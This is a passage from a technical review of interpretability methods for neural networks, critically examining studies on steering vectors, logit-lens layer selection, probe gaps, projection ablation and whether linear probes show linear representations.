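The test checks each unit separately. It detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. A mismatch between a copied state and its new surroundings could well involve only an abnormal combination, so the clean result for ordinary patches doesn't rule out such a mismatch.

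## Whether either readout predicts the effect of an intervention

Activation patching replaces a complete hidden state, so it can't show whether the output depends on the particular direction that a probe has found. Two other interventions change a state along one direction only. *Projection ablation* removes the direction:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Here w is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h · w is how far the state extends along it. *Steering* adds a vector:

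h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. A common choice for d is the *difference of means*, the average state over prompts with one answer minus the average over prompts with other answers.

At the last layer, a researcher can calculate the effect of steering in advance. Ignoring normalisation, adding αd to the state changes the log-probability difference between answers a and b by α(u_a − u_b) · d. In the two-token example, the unembedding rows for "yes" and "no" differ by (0.4, −0.6, 0). Adding (1, 0, 0) to the state therefore raises "yes" by 0.4 nats relative to "no", while adding (0, 0, 5) changes the output of a probe on the third coordinate but leaves the log-probabilities unchanged. At earlier layers, the rest of the network may amplify, cancel or transform the added vector, so only experiments can show which readout better predicts the effect.

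### Choosing a layer for steering

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the logit lens can be used to choose the layer to steer. Billa scored each layer by the lens's accuracy, the share of prompts for which it ranks the correct next token first in the whole vocabulary, rather than by a log-probability. To test steering, Billa chose one answer as the target, added its difference-of-means vector to the model's activations on prompts with other answers, and measured the rise in the target's probability.

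The main model was Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0. On five groups of prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the lens's accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The effect of steering followed a similar pattern, and its rank correlation with lens accuracy across layers was between 0.72 and 0.87 within each group. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities tend to rise towards the output, but a pooled correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for layer number.

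In one demonstration, the vector pointed from prompts about London to prompts about Paris. Adding it at layer 22, where the lens was right 20% of the time, made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The text didn't change when the vector was added at layer 13, where the lens was never right. A small OLMo 2 model showed the same pattern: the intervention worked at layer 13 of 16 but failed at layer 8.

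Billa also compared several rules for choosing the layer. The table shows the rise in the target's probability for the three groups that had enough target prompts to test a trained probe.

| Prompts | Best layer, by trying all | Layer with best lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Layer with best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
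| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The lens identified the best layer each time, but only because Billa excluded the final layer. With that layer included, the lens would have selected it for geography, even though steering there has almost no effect in that case. Always steering at the second-to-last layer did nearly as well and requires no measurement.

The trained probe, a logistic regression, predicted the effect of steering poorly for sequences and geography. Its accuracy was above 93% at every layer, and Billa concludes that the existence of some linear boundary doesn't matter for steering. The conclusion is plausible, but this is a weak test of it. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to separate those from the rest, as the description suggests, always guessing "not November" would have been right 98% of the time.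 A fairer test would use balanced classes and a score that doesn't saturate, such as description length.

Selecting the steering layer with a tuned lens also worked worse than selecting it with the plain lens in four of the five groups, even though the tuned lens decodes answers earlier. Steering at the tuned lens's layer gave 8% of the best possible effect for analogies and slightly lowered the target's probability for arithmetic. Billa's explanation is that the plain lens measures the vector's direct route to the unembedding, which steering relies on.

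Near the output, adding the difference-of-means vector for "Paris" mostly raises the logit of "Paris". This is close to setting the answer directly, so we would expect the lens to predict the outcome. The London demonstration is therefore not evidence that the model normally uses this direction to work out locations.

### Which concepts respond to steering

Billa then asked whether the lens can predict which concepts respond to steering at all. The test used pairs of answer words, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", with about 88 prompts per word. For 24 pairs, Billa compared the highest lens accuracy at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

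Some of this correlation comes from pairs where both numbers are close to zero. Among pairs with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to 0.50 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 for Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 for the Qwen and Llama models. Each of these correlations was computed from 9 to 14 pairs.

A more serious problem is that lens accuracy may reflect how strongly the prompts elicit either answer, rather than whether the state distinguishes between them. A lens that always gave "Europe" would be right on half the prompts, and no pair scored above 49.5% on Gemma-2-2B. Steering is easier when the model is already close to outputting one of the two answers, so the correlation between lens accuracy and steering could arise even if the state held no information about continents. This would also explain why lens accuracy on one model predicts steering on another almost as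 well as on the same one (the correlation from Qwen-1.5B to Llama-8B was 0.85). It can't be the full explanation, because the lens reached about 70% for continents on Llama-8B. The log-probability of "Europe" minus that of "Asia" would settle the question, since anything that raises both log-probabilities equally cancels out.

The pair "even" and "odd" fits this reading. Its lens accuracy on Gemma-2-2B was 27%, yet steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa passed the steering vector itself through the unembedding, "odd" ranked below 13,000th. The case needs checking, because the paper elsewhere gives a lens accuracy of 2% for parity. Scoring the vector through the unembedding tests Billa's explanation more directly than lens accuracy does, but across concepts it predicted steering less well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

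### The probe gap

The lens can miss information that a more flexible readout would find. Billa measures how much with the *probe gap*,

Δ(ℓ) = A_mlp(ℓ) − A_lin(ℓ)

where A_lin is the lens accuracy at layer ℓ. A_mlp is the accuracy after a small trained network has corrected the state, before the same unembedding decodes it. At the best layers of Gemma-2-2B, the gap was 0.14 for word changes such as plurals and opposites, 0.18 for analogies, 0.22 for arithmetic, 0.24 for sequences and 0.72 for geography, where the trained network reached 100% and the lens 28%.

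Billa distinguishes three cases. If even the trained network fails, the concept is absent and no steering method can work. If the trained network succeeds but the lens fails, the concept is present in a nonlinear form, and difference-of-means steering will fail. If the lens succeeds, steering works.

The gap doesn't show that the form is nonlinear, because the nonlinear readout, unlike the other, is also trained on the right answers. A tuned lens, whose correction is linear, raised accuracy on geography at layer 22 from 26% to 70%. Much of the information was therefore linearly decodable, in directions that the unembedding doesn't use.

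The first of the three claims is also too strong. Steering adds information, so the state doesn't have to contain it already. Adding a large enough multiple of the unembedding row for "Paris" to the final state will make any model output "Paris", whatever the prompt.

Billa reports no correlation between the size of the gap and the success of steering. The evidence for the gap comes from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. By layer 13, the trained readout had passed 50% accuracy in three of the five groups, while the lens was still at zero, and steering there changed the target's probability by at most 0.006. The trained readout's accuracy was therefore a misleading guide to steering at these layers. But the lens's zero accuracy would have been enough to predict the failure, so it is unclear what the gap adds.

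### Removing a direction without removing the information

*Refit the Probe* explains why a model can still need the information a probe decodes even if removing the probe's direction doesn't hurt the model's performance. Researchers often conclude from such a result that the model doesn't need the information. Suppose a hidden state holds the same fact twice, as h = (y, y), where y is +1 or −1, and a probe uses the first coordinate. Projection ablation with w = (1, 0) leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one trained on the ablated states reads y from the second coordinate without error. If the later layers use the second coordinate, the model performs as well as before, even though it needs y for the task.

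In 58 of 60 small trained networks, a probe refitted after one direction was removed came within 0.02 of its earlier accuracy. The networks had four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. They included transformers, Mamba models (which carry a running state forward instead of using attention) and two older recurrent designs. The tasks were parity, a running product of permutations of three objects, and the nesting depth of brackets.

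On parity and permutations, removing one direction cost the networks at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance, so a researcher might have concluded that they didn't use the information. *Refit the Probe* then applied a stronger test, *iterative nullspace projection*, which earlier work had introduced:

1. Fit a probe and project out its direction.
2. Fit a new probe on what remains and project out that direction too.
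3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance, or until 100 directions are gone.
4. Remove the same directions while the network runs, and compare the loss with that from equally many random directions.

In nine of ten combinations of task and network type, the networks now lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. With random directions, they lost at most 3.9%.

The final layer gives an even simpler proof that a small loss of accuracy after an ablation does not show that the model didn't need the information. Only normalisation and the output classifier follow this layer, so its state at each position must contain the information needed for the answer there. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, fine-tuned on the bracket task, a probe on the final layer was 99.0% accurate. Removing the probe's direction eliminated only 0.67% of the model's accuracy above chance.

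The stronger test also has limits. In one small Mamba network trained on parity, 23 removals, again at the final layer, reduced a fresh linear probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance is 50%), but the network still solved the task perfectly well. The answer must therefore have remained in a form that linear probes couldn't recover, perhaps one that the normalisation step exposed.

### When a large loss misleads

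A drop in accuracy after ablation is ambiguous too. On the bracket task, removing a single direction reduced a small transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe still recovered the nesting depth with 100% accuracy. The later layers depended on that direction even though the depth was still in the state. The drop therefore shows how sensitive the model is to one change in how the depth is encoded, but not whether it could work without that information.

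Removing many directions can also disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the property. When *Refit the Probe* deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions from the same kind of transformer, deleting the probe's directions removed 93% of the accuracy above chance, but deleting random ones removed 59%. With 32 directions, the losses were 83% and 4%, which is much better evidence that the probe's directions matter. One of the recurrent networks lost 57% when 32 of the probe's directions were deleted and 28% when 32 random ones were, so about half of the 57% loss could be unrelated to the property.

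Removing even a single direction needs to be compared with removing a random one. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on parity, removing the probe's direction did no more damage than removing a random direction at 22 of 24 layers.

Probe accuracy also poorly predicted the layer where ablation would reduce accuracy the most. The table shows the results for the bracket task in three pretrained models after fine-tuning. Losses are again given as shares of accuracy above chance.

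| Model | Layer with the most accurate probe | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

The largest losses varied between the four training runs of each model, with standard deviations of about 20 points, so their exact size means little, but the order of the two layers was the same in all three models. Since one direction can be fragile at layer 9 and redundant at layer 22, the table doesn't show that layer 9 is where the model needs the nesting depth most. The study didn't use the logit lens, so its results don't show whether the lens would have predicted the fragile layer any better.

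### Features that feed the probe and features that feed the output

If a probe and the model's output depend on different parts of the network, an intervention can change one without the other. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) approximated the feed-forward steps of Gemma-2-2B with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a trained substitute that expresses those steps as a small number of active, often interpretable features. They then traced which features contribute to the probe's output and which contribute to the model's.

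For each prompt they traced two numbers, the logit of the next token and the score of a linear probe, θ · h, where θ is a difference-of-means direction. The probes covered toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness, and whether a question needs several steps or one remembered fact. They then switched off the features that appeared in only one of the two tracings, and recorded the probe's score and whether the most likely next token changed. The percentages in brackets are the shares of prompts on which that token changed.

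| Concept (layer of the probe) | Original score | Score without probe-only features | Score without output-only features | Ratio of output-only to probe-only features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (22) | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 1.83 |
| Sentiment (21) | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 1.94 |
| Reasoning (15) | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | 4.15 |
| Truthfulness (14) | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 1.77 |

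The output-only group was 1.77 to 4.15 times as large as the probe-only group. Only reasoning reached the top of that range, and there the probe had a negative score on every test prompt and few features contributed to it. In Llama-3.2-1B the ratio ranged from 0.83 to 3.23, so the output circuit is not always the larger one. That range excludes truthfulness, for which the probe was barely better than guessing.

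Palit and colleagues conclude that forming a concept and producing a token rely on separate, non-overlapping circuits, but their results for the shared features contradict the claim that the circuits don't overlap. Switching off the about 166 features common to both tracings lowered the toxicity score to 36.5, further than switching off the probe-only features did, and changed 38% of the tokens. For truthfulness, switching off the shared features lowered the score to 2.9 and changed 67% of the tokens.

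The way the features were sorted also partly explains the separation in the table. A feature counts as output-only if, according to the tracing, it affects the token and not the probe, so the ablation mainly confirms that the tracing worked. Any output-only feature after the probe's layer couldn't have changed the probe's score. The ablation table has no row for ablating an equal number of random features, which would show how easily any disturbance changes the next token. A token that stays in first place may still have lost several nats of log-probability, so the zeros in the probe-only column don't show that probe-only features have no effect on the output.

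The experiment shows that a large change in a probe's score need not change the model's answer. Lowering the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 did not change the text on any prompt.

Palit and colleagues traced the probe at the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, rather than the layer where the probe was most accurate. They take the steep rise as a sign that the model is actively building the concept there. Accuracy is a weaker guide because information written at layer 5 can remain in the hidden state until layer 25, so a probe at layer 25 may be accurate even though that layer contributed nothing. Toxicity was decodable from the early layers, but its score rose fastest at layer 22.

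The distinction is sensible, but the score measures it imperfectly. The raw score grows with the size of the whole hidden state, and Reblitz-Richardson found that activation size in another model increased eightfold from early to late layers. A steep rise in the score near the output could partly reflect that growth. Dividing each score by the typical size of the states at its layer would help rule this out.

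### Whether linear decoding shows a linear representation

Steering along a probe's direction assumes that the network represents the property along that direction, so that moving a state along it changes the property and little else. An accurate probe doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a network represents a quantity z as the state (z, z²). A probe on the first coordinate recovers z exactly. To change z from 1 to 3, a researcher adds (2, 0) to the state (1, 1) and gets (3, 1), but the state the network itself produces for z = 3 is (3, 9). The probe now outputs 3, while any later layer that uses the second coordinate still receives 1, the value that coordinate has when z is 1 or −1.

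*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that linear decoding is almost guaranteed in a large enough network. The argument uses a known result about random features. A weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions of an input, such as cosines with random frequencies, can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of that input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a network's activations, so it can succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

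They contrast this with what they call a *linear world model*, whose states have the form

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x)

where z(x) lists the properties of interest, W and μ are fixed, and the remainder ε is small. This is a much stricter condition than having a direction for each property, because the properties must account for most of the variation in the states. One of their tests for it, *reverse predictivity*, turns the probe around. It predicts the hidden state from the properties and reports the share of the state's variance explained. If a state is (z, 3r), where r is unrelated to z and both have variance 1, an ordinary probe recovers z perfectly, but z explains only 1 part in 10 of the state's variance.

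In a simulation with two properties, a probe on an untrained network was nearly perfect once the network was about 100 units wide, but reverse predictivity levelled off near 0.2. In networks trained to report the properties, reverse predictivity was 0.78 at a width of 1,024, or 0.99 if the training penalised large weights. An ordinary probe was perfect on both kinds of trained network.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested vision models on cartoon scenes in which they controlled the positions of four people and two animals. On DINOv3, a model from Meta trained without labels, linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the hidden states. For an untrained copy of the network, the two figures were 33% and 2%, although a better-tuned probe raised the 33% to 66%. Random features therefore explain much, but not all, of the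 probe's success at this size.

Twelve positions can't fully explain a state of 768 numbers, however well the network represents them, so the 18% should be compared with the most that any twelve directions could explain. In one set of scenes, that maximum was 61% and the positions explained 21%, or about a third of it, compared with a twentieth for untrained networks. Probes trained on scenes in one drawing style worked less well on scenes in another. Their average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

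These results show that an accurate probe is not enough to conclude that a property is one of the main axes along which the network organises its input. They don't refute the ordinary claim that networks represent properties as directions. A general-purpose model has to keep track of thousands of properties, so any dozen of them should account for a small share of the variance in its states. Within the DINOv3 family, the positions could be decoded more accurately from larger models, even though they accounted for a smaller share of the variance in those models.

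Kutluozen and colleagues expect that directions from networks that fail their tests will steer well on familiar inputs but worse on new kinds of input or new combinations of properties. They haven't tested this, and all their pretrained networks were vision models. One could test it in a language model by computing reverse predictivity for a set of concepts, steering each concept with vectors from one style of prompt, and measuring how much the change in the log-probability difference shrinks on prompts in another style.
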